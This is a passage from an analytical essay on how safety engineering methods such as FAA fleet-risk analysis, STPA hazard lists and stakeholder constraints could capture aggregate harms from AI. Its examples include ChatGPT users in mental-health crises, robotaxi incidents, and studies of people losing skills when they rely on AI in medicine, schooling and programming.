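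The FAA compared a single best estimate with the guideline, without fully accounting for how far off the estimate might be. Engineers sometimes varied one input to see how the result changed, but they didn't vary all the uncertain inputs together. The FAA also had no documented process for independent review. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian that he needed the probability that pilots would respond wrongly to a failure for one analysis. The pilots he consulted gave wildly different answers, and he settled on 1 in 100. In his view, TARAM "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative".

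The National Academies also found no documentation on when or how to add in the risks from other problems with the same type of aircraft. TARAM adds up the risk from one problem across thousands of aircraft. If a type of aircraft had five unrelated problems, each with a fleet risk of 0.015, each would meet the guideline of 0.02, but the total of 0.075 would be nearly four times the guideline.

### Adding up the hazards as well as the vehicles

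The car industry has a similar difficulty. Under ISO 26262, the road vehicle standard that ties hazards to malfunction, engineers rate each hazardous event by how badly it could injure people, how often cars are in the relevant driving situation, and how easily the driver could stay in control. These ratings determine how much care the engineers must take to prevent that event. The ratings do not account for how many cars have the part that could malfunction, and engineers tend to rate each hazard separately. UL 4600, a safety standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, recommends summing the risk from all the hazards instead.

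Assessing hazards one at a time can give a very different answer from adding them up. Suppose a driverless car has 100 hazards, each of which kills one person per 10 billion miles. Ordinary driving in the United States kills slightly more than one person per 100 million miles, so the death rate from each hazard is about a hundredth of the rate for human drivers. Together, though, the hazards kill one person per 100 million miles, which makes the car only a little safer than a human driver.

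Adding up risks requires a list of hazards that don't overlap. For example, an analyst who lists a car "failing to detect a cyclist" and "braking too late" as separate hazards may count the same death twice, because the first can cause the second.

### Signs of mental health emergencies among ChatGPT users

An AI company can do a similar calculation with users in place of aircraft. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this comes to

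800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 people a week

A tester who followed a thousand users for a week would expect to find fewer than one such person. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or 1.2 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Adding the two figures would probably count some people twice, and multiplying either by 52 to get a yearly total could count the same person once for every week in which they show signs.

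The figure of 560,000 corresponds to the 8.8 short circuits in the ACME example, before the engineer has worked out how many of them lead to a crash, so it is not a fleet risk. Many of these people would have been ill anyway. To estimate the total harm, an analyst would need to know how often ChatGPT makes such a person worse, and how much worse. OpenAI's percentages don't include either number.

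The FAA has a rule for cases like this. If an emergency exit is faulty, some people might have died in the evacuation even with a working exit, so the engineer counts only the extra deaths. For ChatGPT, the equivalent is

Harm = bad outcomes with ChatGPT − bad outcomes the same people would have had without it

Suppose ChatGPT makes 2% of the 560,000 worse and helps 1% of them to a similar degree. Each week 11,200 people would be worse off and 5,600 better off. If the percentages were reversed, ChatGPT would do more good than harm, but OpenAI would still report signs of an emergency in 0.07% of users. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who don't use ChatGPT, or who use a different version of it.

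The count itself is also sensitive to small errors. If the true rate were 0.06% or 0.08%, the total would change by 80,000 people.

### When adding up works

A sum of this kind is valid if an analyst can identify the harmful events and knows the exposure, and if the harm from each event doesn't depend on the others.

An engineer can count short circuits by finding the burnt components. Threshold harm can't be counted this way, because nobody can pick out the damage done by one crossing of the lawn. Correlation harm may not be countable this way either. In the essay example, each of the five essays was good, and the problem was that they were too similar.

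The condition that harms must not depend on each other concerns how much harm each event adds, so the events don't have to be statistically independent. If ten aircraft each have a 1% chance of crashing, the expected number of crashes is 0.1, whether the crashes are unrelated or one software fault would bring down all ten at once. (Independence does matter when an engineer multiplies probabilities along a chain of causes.) Expected harm can be summed in the same way if ten crashes together do ten times as much harm as one, which is true if the only loss is deaths on board. Wrong votes on the five-member committee don't add up like this, so correlation harm of that sort fails the condition, as does threshold harm. Feedback harm also fails it, because each catch from the lake makes later catches more damaging.

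Exposure for an airliner means the number of aircraft, the hours they fly and the years they have left. TARAM can handle a failure rate that changes over time. For example, metal fatigue gets worse with age, so the engineer uses each aircraft's age to forecast how many will develop dangerous cracks. This works because flying one aircraft doesn't weaken the wings of another. With feedback harm, one person's use changes the risk to everyone else and may also change how much they use the product. The analyst therefore can't fix the exposure in advance and multiply it by the risk, and instead needs a model of how use changes the conditions, like the equation for the lake.

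Additive harm can also fail this last condition. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download and run can't count the uses. The total harm is still a sum of separate events, but nobody knows how many there are.

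## The argument that a hazard list cannot contain aggregate harms

Fleet risk calculations start from a hazard that someone has already listed, such as a short circuit. When an aggregate harm doesn't come from separate harmful events, it is less clear that there is anything to list. Someone who thinks there isn't can argue from the definitions that Leveson and Thomas give in the *STPA Handbook*:

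1. A hazard is a state that engineers want to prevent. A state that the system has to be in to do its job is not a hazard.
2. Each use that contributes to an aggregate harm is normal, useful operation, like an aircraft in flight.
3. Hazards lie inside a boundary drawn around what the designers control.
4. Users' skills, opinions and choices lie outside that boundary.
5. So no hazard on the list stands for the harm.

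If this is right, neither the assistant's million correct answers nor the profession's lost skills can go on the list.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the premises. The argument considers single uses and the people affected, but some states of a service exist only across many uses. Suppose a navigation app sends nine in ten drivers down the same side street, and the street jams. The app's makers control the routes, so this state is inside even a narrow boundary around the app. The app could also give directions without being in this state. A sceptic would need another premise to exclude such cases, and it is hard to see what would support it.

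### Normal parts, dangerous whole

The Handbook's first example of a hazard is that aircraft violate minimum separation standards in flight. Under radar control, airliners at cruising height must usually stay at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Two airliners can break this rule while each is working perfectly and on the route its airline planned, because being too close is a property of the pair. Leveson and Thomas link this hazard to four losses: death or injury, damage to the aircraft, mission failure and dissatisfied customers.

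The first two premises are true of these airliners, since engineers don't want to prevent flying and each aircraft is operating normally. There is still a hazard, so a system can be unsafe even when every part is behaving normally. If the system is an assistant together with all its users, a single conversation is only a component, and the Handbook's criteria exclude component-level causes from the list anyway.

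Studying a system's parts separately can mislead. Older methods divide a system into components, examine each one and combine the results. This works if the components operate independently, behave the same alone as they do together, and aren't subject to feedback loops. Five committee members who all use one AI tool don't err independently, and fishermen who deplete a shared lake are in a feedback loop. STPA was designed for systems in which these assumptions fail.

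The comparison with aircraft has a limit. Loss of separation usually involves two identifiable aircraft, and a controller can turn one of them away. Nobody can fix a profession's loss of skill by redirecting one conversation. That makes the harm harder to prevent, but people can still describe it.

The US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, covers harm from planned operation more directly. Its definition of a "mishap", the Department of Defense's term for an accident, includes damage to the environment from planned events. Suppose an air base washes its aircraft every week with a solvent, as the manual instructs, and over the years some of it reaches the groundwater. The pollution counts as a mishap even though no single wash went wrong. The standard also defines an environmental impact as an adverse change "wholly or partially caused by the system or its use", so the pollution would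 count even if a nearby factory had contributed to it. Since 2012 the standard has included tasks, which a contract can require, for analysing environmental hazards and the hazards of several systems working together.

The clause about planned events applies only to the environment, so it doesn't directly support listing lost skills. It does show that a mainstream safety standard can call the result of normal operation a mishap.

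The rule about states that a system needs does exclude some cases, and probably should. Few people regret that accountants no longer add up columns of figures by hand. If a profession is happy for its members to give up a skill, giving it up is part of the product's purpose. If no stakeholder values the skill, the analyst has no loss to link a hazard to.

### What a provider controls

The third premise is a fair summary of the Handbook's advice, but who counts as a designer depends on the system. The designers of an airspace include the authorities that write the separation rules. Leveson and Thomas count regulation and the courts as forms of control, and add that incentives can partly control how people behave. For a system that includes a whole profession, the designers might include the professional body, which could gain some control over members' skills by requiring them to pass a test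 without AI every few years.

A sceptic could reply that the freedom to draw a wide boundary matters little if nobody uses it. In their work on safety standards for driverless cars, Koopman and Widen reject keeping the present definitions and interpreting them more generously, because a company that mainly wants to comply has a strong incentive to choose the cheapest interpretation. For the same reason, a company that may choose its own boundary will probably draw it around its own product. This explains why aggregate harms might be missing from companies' hazard lists, but it doesn't show that nobody could draw up a list that includes them.

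The fourth premise, that users' skills, opinions and choices lie outside the boundary, is the weakest. The provider of an AI assistant makes several decisions that affect all three:

- **Defaults.** The assistant can give the finished answer straight away, or ask users to try a step first.
- **Memory.** If the assistant keeps a record of past conversations, it can detect that someone has asked for the same kind of help 200 times.
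- **Variety of output.** The provider can make the assistant offer different users different outlines for an essay, or several outlines to each.
- **Access.** The provider decides who may use the assistant, how much, and for which tasks.

None of this amounts to full control, because users can ignore a hint or switch to another product, but STPA doesn't require it. Leveson and Thomas warn analysts not to confuse control with obedience. An air traffic controller can send an instruction that the pilots never receive or don't follow, but the pilots are still part of the system. Much of the later analysis examines how such instructions can fail.

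Analysts have already put users inside the system boundary for AI systems. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three AI systems, including a model that warns doctors when a premature baby may be developing sepsis. They drew one boundary around the doctors' use of the model, and one of the hazards inside it, that the doctor misunderstands the model's output, is a state of a user's mind. They also found that the doctor's place in the control diagram depends on hospital policy. Doctors are at the top if they are free to ignore the alarm, but below the warning system if the hospital requires them to use it.

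A further difficulty is that a provider that treated its users' opinions as something to control might do more harm than the convergence of opinion it was trying to prevent. The provider could more safely define the hazard by what the assistant does, such as presenting only one side of a contested question, and leave users to draw their own conclusions. The provider can control that hazard, but it is only a proxy for the harm, because users might see several views and still converge on one.

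### A hazard that meets the criteria

One well-formed hazard is enough to refute the sweeping claim about hazard methods. Suppose a region has 2,000 accountants, all of whom use AI assistants. On the busiest days of the year they have 1,000 tax returns that cannot wait. An accountant without an assistant can finish five a day, so to get through an outage the region needs

1,000 ÷ 5 = 200 accountants who can work unaided

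An analyst who draws a population boundary around the accountants, their assistants and the professional body could then list this hazard:

*Fewer than 200 of the region's accountants can complete a tax return unaided.*

It is a state of the whole system, because no single accountant can be in it. In a worst-case environment, such as an outage on one of the busiest days, it leads to a loss. It is also a state to prevent, because the assistants can do their job well while 200 people stay in practice. A missing ability can qualify as a hazard, since Leveson and Thomas list "satellite is unable to collect scientific data" as one.

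The rest of the method works as usual. Inverting the hazard gives the constraint that at least 200 accountants must be able to work unaided. Leveson and Thomas also suggest writing a constraint for what should happen if prevention fails. Here, it might require the professional body to detect when the number falls below 200 and arrange cover.

The sweeping version of the argument therefore fails. But the example is easy because a number separates safe from unsafe, the loss is clear, and so far it makes no difference whether the accountants all use the same company's product. A better argument against hazard methods would start from cases that lack these features.

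### When nobody knows the safe level

Leveson and Thomas tell analysts not to use the word "unsafe" in a hazard. "Aircraft experiences unsafe flight" doesn't specify what is wrong with the flight, and analysts who write such hazards struggle with the rest of the analysis. The same objection applies to "users depend too much on the assistant" and "opinions become excessively similar", because "too much" and "excessively" are just as vague. To replace them, someone would have to know how much dependence or similarity a society can tolerate.

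The problem extends beyond social harms. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) raise it for goal misspecification, where developers train an AI system towards a goal that differs from the one they intended. They ask whether misspecification becomes a hazardous event only when it threatens billions of dollars of damage, or when a certain number of deaths is reasonably foreseeable, and who should decide.

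Engineers can list a hazard before they know the numbers in its matching constraint. In one of the Handbook's examples, the hazard is that an aircraft doesn't slow down enough after landing. The constraint requires deceleration to begin within "TBD seconds" and reach at least "TBD m/s²", where TBD stands for "to be determined".

They can do so because they know how to work the numbers out. If an aircraft touches down at 70 metres per second with 1,500 metres of runway left, it has to slow at an average of at least

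70² ÷ (2 × 1,500) ≈ 1.6 m/s²

The figure of 200 accountants comes from a similar calculation. There is no comparable formula for how alike a country's essays or opinions can become before something goes wrong. An analyst who wrote "similarity exceeds TBD" would have no plan for replacing the TBD with a number.

UK safety regulation partly avoids the need for a safe level by requiring whoever is responsible for a risk to make it "as low as reasonably practicable". Feakins and colleagues explain that the responsible party may stop when the burden of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A provider could apply this to similarity by making its outputs more varied until further variety noticeably lowered their quality. It would still need evidence that similarity does some harm, because otherwise any loss of quality would be disproportionate.

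The strength of this objection depends on the harm. It is weak when a loss follows from a shortage of something countable, such as accountants or grid operators, and strong when people agree that they dislike a trend but can't say at what point it would cause a loss.

### The worst-case clause

A condition counts as a hazard if it would lead to a loss in some worst-case environment, however rare. That definition suits a chemical plant, but it seems too broad for a popular service. If millions of people use the same email provider, an outage at the worst possible time would lead to deaths. The same is true of maps, search engines and mobile phones. If wide use counts as a hazard, every successful service has that hazard, and the list doesn't help anyone decide what to change.

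The rule that excludes "aircraft in flight" doesn't clearly exclude wide use, because an assistant can answer one person's question whether or not ten million other people use it. The provider wants those users for revenue, but the assistant would work without them.

A better answer is to describe the dangerous condition more narrowly. Using mains power is not much of a hazard for a hospital unless it has no working generator. Similarly, the hazard with the assistant is that many people rely on it and too few could manage without it. Preventing this does not require making the assistant less popular.

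Narrowing also works for correlation harm, even though the spread of the tool contributes to that harm. On the five-member committee, the tool's output alone determined the vote once three members used it. The condition to list is therefore "a majority of the members rely on the same tool", which doesn't depend on how widely the tool is used elsewhere.

The objection does show that the worst-case clause can't separate serious hazards from far-fetched ones, because it leaves out how likely the worst case is. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards at this stage, so an analyst using a population boundary would have to omit or combine many imaginable ones.

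### When several companies contribute

The 2,000 accountants are unlikely to all use the same assistant. Suppose five companies each have 400 of them as customers. The region still needs 200 accountants who can work unaided, but each company's hazard analysis now covers only its own customers. How many of its 400 should each company make sure still practice working unaided?

The answer depends on what the company assumes about the other four, which are part of its environment. If it takes the worst-case clause literally, it must assume that their customers have lost the skill completely, so it has to keep all 200 accountants itself. If it assumes that the other 1,600 accountants are still in practice, it needn't keep any.

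| Each company's assumption | In practice per company | In the whole region |
|---|---|---|
| The other companies' customers have all lost the skill | 200 | 1,000 |
| The other companies' customers have all kept it | 0 | 0 |
| Someone has assigned equal shares of the 200 | 40 | 200 |

Under the pessimistic assumption, the region keeps five times as many accountants in practice as it needs, and the companies pay for it. Under the optimistic assumption, every company's analysis shows no hazard, and nobody in the region can do a tax return when the assistants fail. Only the last row gives the right total, and no company can work out the figure of 40 from facts about its own product. Feinberg described the same difficulty for air pollution.

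STPA has not solved this problem for AI. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) use the method in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* to trace how people could lose control of AI systems. They accept that hazards can arise while every AI operates exactly as its developers trained it, and they include gradual loss of control among people's concerns. But their analysis covers a simple arrangement in which one controller manages one process, and they list systems with no single controller among the cases they have not yet fully addressed.

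A regulator or professional body with authority over all five companies would remove most of the difficulty. Until there is one, an analyst can still draw the boundary around the region and list the hazard, but it isn't obvious who would read the list.

### What analysts have listed so far

Published STPA analyses of AI include social harms, but mostly at the scale of one product. Rismani and colleagues went furthest in the losses they listed. They interviewed eight people and ran a workshop with 15 to study the text-to-image tools that artists use to plan films. Two of the six resulting losses are loss of creativity and loss of diversity, which are both close to the worry that AI makes people's work more alike.

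The hazards are narrower. Rismani and colleagues analysed these tools at three stages and found three hazards at each. For example, when engineers prepare the training data, it may lack diverse representation. When they build the tool, it may produce an image that doesn't match the prompt. When an artist uses it, the artist may be unable to make a video that meets the client's requirements. The three case studies contain 28 hazards, and none of them is a state of a whole population of users. If ten thousand artists each made a video that met the client's requirements, using images that matched the prompts, all the videos could look the same without any hazard on the list having occurred.

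Rismani and colleagues thought a boundary around "use of the demo" was too vague, because the possible uses are open-ended and an analyst couldn't tell whether anyone inside the boundary could control a given hazard. So they analysed one artist producing one storyboard, where people can change the prompts and filters or decide not to publish. This sensibly applies the Handbook's advice about control, but it leaves the population out of the analysis. They still report that the analysis drew attention to how filters for English words might influence changes in vocabulary, a wider effect they believe nobody had recognised before. An analysis of one product can therefore lead people to notice a slow social effect, even if that effect doesn't become a hazard on the list.

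*Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, by Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, draws wider system boundaries and comes closer to representing aggregate harm. One of its two cases is a score that estimates how likely a patient is to misuse prescription drugs. The paper reports that most US states use such scores, often from the same company. The system it analyzes includes doctors, pharmacists and patients as well as the software, and the hazards it lists include doctors abandoning patients and patients giving up on the medical system.

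The analysis also describes how this could happen. Doctors are under pressure over the combined scores of all their patients, so a doctor may refuse a patient who needs treatment to improve the total. The patient may then look for drugs illegally, where the risk of overdose is higher. Jatho and colleagues point out that overdose deaths rose while prescriptions fell. That fits their account but doesn't confirm it, since many other things affect overdose deaths.

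In their other case, police use of face recognition, they separated losses to individuals, such as a wrongful arrest, from losses they could describe only for society as a whole, such as the loss of justice for a whole group. At least two of their 21 hazards make sense only across many searches. One is that the software performs differently for different demographic groups, which no single search could reveal. Another is "reinforcing classification feedback loops". These loops may be better described as a cause of hazards than as a state of the system, but their inclusion shows that analysts using STPA can include feedback harm in a hazard list.

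Scale matters in both cases. Jatho and colleagues calculate that if police ran a 99.9% accurate system on about 5.4 million adults in New York City, it would misidentify 5,400 of them. For the drug score, they cite research on similar models in which only 11% of the patients with the top 1% of scores were true positives, which would mean 890 false alarms among 1,000 such patients. They list the corresponding hazard as "excessive false positives" but don't specify how many would be excessive. They have therefore listed a hazard that exists only across a population, but in the sort of wording that the Handbook warns against.

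These two papers are modest evidence because neither team set out to find aggregate harms, so the gaps in their lists don't show that STPA can't identify such harms. Jatho and colleagues also had no direct access to the systems they analysed and worked from manuals, patents and other research. Neither paper reports that a listed hazard led anyone to prevent a harm.

### Safety constraints instead of more hazards

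Koopman and Widen propose keeping hazard analysis and adding safety constraints to handle harms that are hard to write as hazards. These constraints are limits that stakeholders place on risk or on other aspects of the system. A system is acceptably safe if it meets all its constraints, and controlling the risk from hazards is normally one of them. STPA derives constraints by inverting hazards, but under this proposal a constraint can come directly from the people affected, even if nobody has identified a hazard behind it.

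Koopman and Widen also change the definition of risk. Engineers usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity. Koopman and Widen instead combine the probability of "a loss, or pattern of losses" with its importance to stakeholders, which need not grow in proportion to the number of losses. They also count negative effects on society as losses.

Suppose driverless cars cut a country's road deaths from 1,000 a year to 500, while pedestrian deaths double from 200 to 400. An analyst who looks only at total deaths would approve, even though pedestrians, who may never have chosen to ride in one of these cars, rise from 20% of deaths to 80%. Koopman and Widen give this kind of case, without the numbers, as one that some stakeholders would find unacceptable despite the lives saved. A constraint that pedestrian deaths must not rise would rule it out.

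Several of Koopman and Widen's real examples are also patterns. Of the 74 robotaxi incidents that San Francisco's fire department reported, 11 were around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. That concentration may be objectionable even if each incident was minor. In another case, a group of robotaxis stopped together, reportedly because a nearby concert had overloaded the mobile phone network. Stopping is sensible for one car that has lost its connection, but when many cars depend on the same network, they can all stop at once and block the street, which is a correlation harm. Koopman and Widen ask what would happen after an earthquake.

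Regulators already act on patterns of losses in some cases. The US road safety agency investigated one driver-assistance system after at least 14 crashes with emergency vehicles had injured 15 people and killed one. According to Koopman and Widen, the eventual recall was for a pattern of losses with a common theme rather than a specific fault that engineers could reproduce.

Constraints are practical because a company can test its own product against them. Koopman and Widen suggest that a robotaxi should avoid a road where another robotaxi has just got stuck, so that stuck cars don't cluster. Engineers can program this without modelling a whole city's traffic. A school might likewise require a writing assistant to give pupils in the same class different essay outlines. Nobody would first have to prove how much similarity is harmful, just as a council can set a speed limit without proving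 that one mile an hour more would be dangerous.

The drawback is that stakeholders mostly ask for limits on harms they have already noticed, whereas STPA gives analysts a procedure for deriving constraints from losses. San Francisco's firefighters could complain about a robotaxi because it was blocking their engine, but people who are slowly losing a skill may not notice until they need it.

Constraints on one company's product also don't limit the combined effect of several companies' products. Two robotaxi firms could each keep their cars away from their own stuck vehicles and still fill the same street. It is even harder to see how a driving rule could stop robotaxis from drawing passengers away from safer buses and trains, one of Koopman and Widen's own concerns. Koopman and Widen define constraints broadly enough to let a city limit the number of robotaxis or change the fares. But someone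 would have to study the whole transport system to choose the limit, which is the work they wanted to spare the vehicle's engineers.

Koopman and Widen offered their definitions in 2024 as the start of a discussion. Feakins and colleagues wrote in 2026 that safety engineers increasingly count some psychological harms alongside physical and environmental ones, but that there is still considerable debate over how far to extend the scope to harms that depend on the social setting.

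### The version that survives

A defender of the original argument can keep its spirit by replacing most of its premises:

1. A hazard list for one product can usefully contain only conditions that someone can define and that the product's makers can do something about.
2. Some aggregate harms depend on the combined effect of several companies' products, or on a level of something that nobody knows how to set.
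3. So a hazard list for one product will either omit those harms or refer to them in words like "excessive".

This argument concerns lists for single products and applies to fewer harms than the original. It applies to the accountants with five different assistants until somebody assigns the shares. It applies most strongly to a gradual convergence of opinion across many products, which has no agreed limit and nobody to divide one up. It doesn't apply to a navigation app that jams a street by itself, because the app's makers can define that condition and change it.

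## Loss of skill among people who rely on AI

Reliance on AI could leave people less skilled in three ways. An experienced doctor may get worse at a task after months of leaving it to AI. A student who uses AI from the start may never learn the task. And a country may end up with too few people who can do the work, or check it, when the AI can't.

Only the shortage of skilled people is an aggregate harm across users. A doctor's skill may fade over hundreds of separate uses, but an investigator could study the loss by looking at that doctor alone. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses "deskilling" only for the loss of a skill that someone once had. It points out that each decision to delegate may be reasonable, even though the decisions together erode the skill. Whether a country has a shortage depends on how many people lose the skill or never gain it, and on how many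 skilled people the country needs.

### From individual losses to a shortage

Suppose 1,000 people in a profession can do some task unaided. Each year 4% of them retire and 40 newcomers learn the task, so the number stays at 1,000. Then AI arrives. Another 3% a year fall out of practice, and only half of the newcomers learn to work without AI. If Nₜ is the number who can work unaided in year t, then

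Nₜ₊₁ = 0.93 × Nₜ + 20

The number falls to about 631 after ten years and 453 after twenty, and eventually levels off near 286. The profession may still employ as many people as before, so a headcount would not show the change.

If only the existing members were affected, 779 people could still work unaided after ten years, and the number would level off at 571. If only the newcomers were affected, the number would be 832 after ten years and would level off at 500. With these figures, poor training of newcomers does less damage at first but more in the long run.

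Deskilling may also be easier to notice and correct than a failure to learn the skill in the first place. *AI as Teammate* calls it the most visible failure, because earlier assessments show what the person could once do, and the remedy is in principle to restore the practice. A learner who never had the skill has no earlier score to compare with.

The rates in this example are invented. Researchers have started to measure both kinds of individual loss, but mostly over periods much shorter than a career.

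### Doctors who work without AI again

The best-known evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced such software and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures before and in 145 of 648 after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, with a 95% confidence interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

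This was not a randomised trial, so the fall may have other causes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, though a loss of skill would be expected to lower both. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took years to build. The doctors may have tried less hard when the software was off.

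A later Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such fall. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The trial measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

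| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only significant change was the inexperienced doctors' improvement while they had AI. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the doctors neither gained nor lost skill from using it. But the trial can't rule out a loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. Some of the inexperienced doctors also did very few procedures in the last phase, and one did only 14.

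The Polish doctors were also still using AI in some procedures when researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear after doctors stop using AI. If so, their skill would recover during a long outage but could still be low on the first day. The software didn't measurably help the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may never have come to rely on it.

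### Students and programmers who learn with AI

There is more experimental evidence about learners. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each session, students practised mathematics problems and then took an exam without any help. One group practised with a chat interface much like ChatGPT, another with a version that had safeguards designed to protect learning, and a third with only their notes and textbook.

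Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice but 17% lower on the exam than students who never had AI. The version with safeguards raised practice scores by 127% and almost eliminated the harm to exam scores, but didn't improve them. Bastani and colleagues report that students often asked the ordinary chatbot for solutions and copied them, and didn't notice they were learning less. The sessions covered about 15% of the mathematics curriculum, so the trial doesn't show what years of such practice would do.

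In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and the group that had had the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points (Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17%). That group had not completed the tasks significantly faster. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks (a median of three, against one) and had to fix them themselves.

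Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who let it write all the code averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones might have learned more anyway. The experiment took about an hour and used a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Shen and Tamkin expect more harm from coding agents, which leave people less to do.

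Longer studies give a mixed picture:

- *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a university course on proofs in which 75 students, chosen at random, got an AI system earlier than 78 others. Their homework scores rose by 2.56 points, but on a midterm without AI they averaged 69.95 against 71.52 for the others, a difference that was not significant.
- Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. As *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises the results, homework scores rose after students adopted AI, while scores on closed-book exams fell. This is the largest of these studies, but it did not assign AI at random.
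- Karny and colleagues, in an experiment that the same paper cites, found that AI helped at the time and had no detectable effect on skill afterwards, good or bad.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) describes a trial in which 211 American undergraduates had 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. About half were allowed to use AI. On a test without AI, those students scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. Cheating was more common in the AI group and may explain some of the first gain, but Contractor and Reyes estimate that it explains at most about a third. They also combined their results with 22 other estimates from 13 randomised experiments and found that AI improved learning by 0.18 standard deviations on average.

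People tend to learn less when AI does the practice for them and more when it explains or coaches, so these results don't show that AI use generally reduces learning. In the model of the profession, the share of newcomers who learn to work unaided could fall by half or rise, depending on how they use AI. None of these studies measures how many people in a profession can still work unaided, so they are evidence about what might cause a shortage of such people, not about whether there is one.

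### When a lost skill does no harm

Most people are slower at mental arithmetic than clerks were a century ago, and few of them suffer for it. Calculators are cheap, reliable and easy to replace, and the time people once spent on long division can go to something more useful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* argues similarly that a person working with AI is often more capable than they were before, and that research on earlier technologies mostly gives little reason to expect deskilling.

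Letting a skill fade as the tool improves can be sensible. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation whose staff and an automated checker both look for errors. When the checker gets better, an extra unit of human skill prevents fewer errors, so the organisation spends less on practice. In their numerical example, the organisation with the weakest checker catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75% when it first fails. The organisation with the best checker catches 99.3% while the checker works and 21.5% when it first fails.

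If those figures are fixed, the better checker catches more errors overall unless it is out of service more than about 19% of the time. An organisation that cares only about the average would choose it and accept the loss of skill. The reserve matters in at least three situations where the average is the wrong measure.

When an AI provider's servers go down, all its customers lose the tool at once, whereas calculators fail one at a time. This does little harm if the work can wait a day, but much more if the work is urgent or the outage is long. Gan and Gan find that an organisation has more reason to maintain skill when interruptions are long than when they are short and frequent, even if the total downtime is the same. Retraining that starts after the tool fails comes too late for the first cases people must handle without it.

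If thousands of hospitals use the same software and it misses the same kind of growth, they will all make the same error. Nobody announces such an error as they would an outage, so to detect it, some doctors have to work without the software routinely, not just in an emergency. Suppose the software misses growths in 200 of 10,000 patients, and doctors examine a random 500 of the 10,000 without it. About ten of the missed patients will be among the 500. Doctors who catch 75% of such growths will find seven or eight and may notice a pattern, while doctors who catch 21.5% will find about two.

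**Supervision.** People who check an AI's work need some of the skill that the AI replaces. The gap in Shen and Tamkin's debugging questions is therefore worrying, since supervisors of AI-written code have to find its errors. Hazard analysis has the same difficulty. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that safety engineers who start from an AI's draft look mainly for hazards like those already in it. He estimates that they spend 60 to 70% of their effort checking the draft and the rest looking for what it missed. These claims are theoretical, not measured, but they suggest a simple precaution, which is to have the engineers write their own list before they see the AI's.

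None of these conditions applies strongly to mental arithmetic. Because they apply to only some uses of AI, an analyst has to name the skill before deciding whether its loss belongs on a hazard list. A second AI tool could also do part of the checking, if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

### Writing the loss of skill as a hazard

An analyst could try to meet the *STPA Handbook*'s criteria for a hazard with three different boundaries.

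| Boundary | Candidate hazard | Who controls it | Who could measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One interaction | The assistant gives a full solution to a learner who needs the practice | The provider and the user | A teacher, who knows what the learner needs |
| One provider's service | Regular users do worse unaided at a named task than similar people without the service | The provider, in part | The provider or outside researchers, with a randomised trial |
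| A profession | Fewer than N qualified people can do a named task unaided to a stated standard | The professional body, employers and regulators | The body that licenses members, by testing a sample |

#### One interaction

The first candidate hazard fails for a general assistant because the assistant is meant to give solutions, and it usually can't tell a student who is revising from an engineer in a hurry. The hazard works better for a product that a school buys as a tutor. A tutor that hands over the answers isn't doing its job, and the safeguards in the Turkish trial show that designers can do something about it. But the loss is still that one student fails to learn one thing, so even a well-formed hazard doesn't represent a wider shortage of skill.

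#### One provider's service

The hazard defined for a whole service uses a comparison instead of the phrase "too dependent", so nobody has to decide how much dependence is safe. But it also covers harmless losses, such as declining skill at mental arithmetic, unless the analyst lists only tasks that matter.

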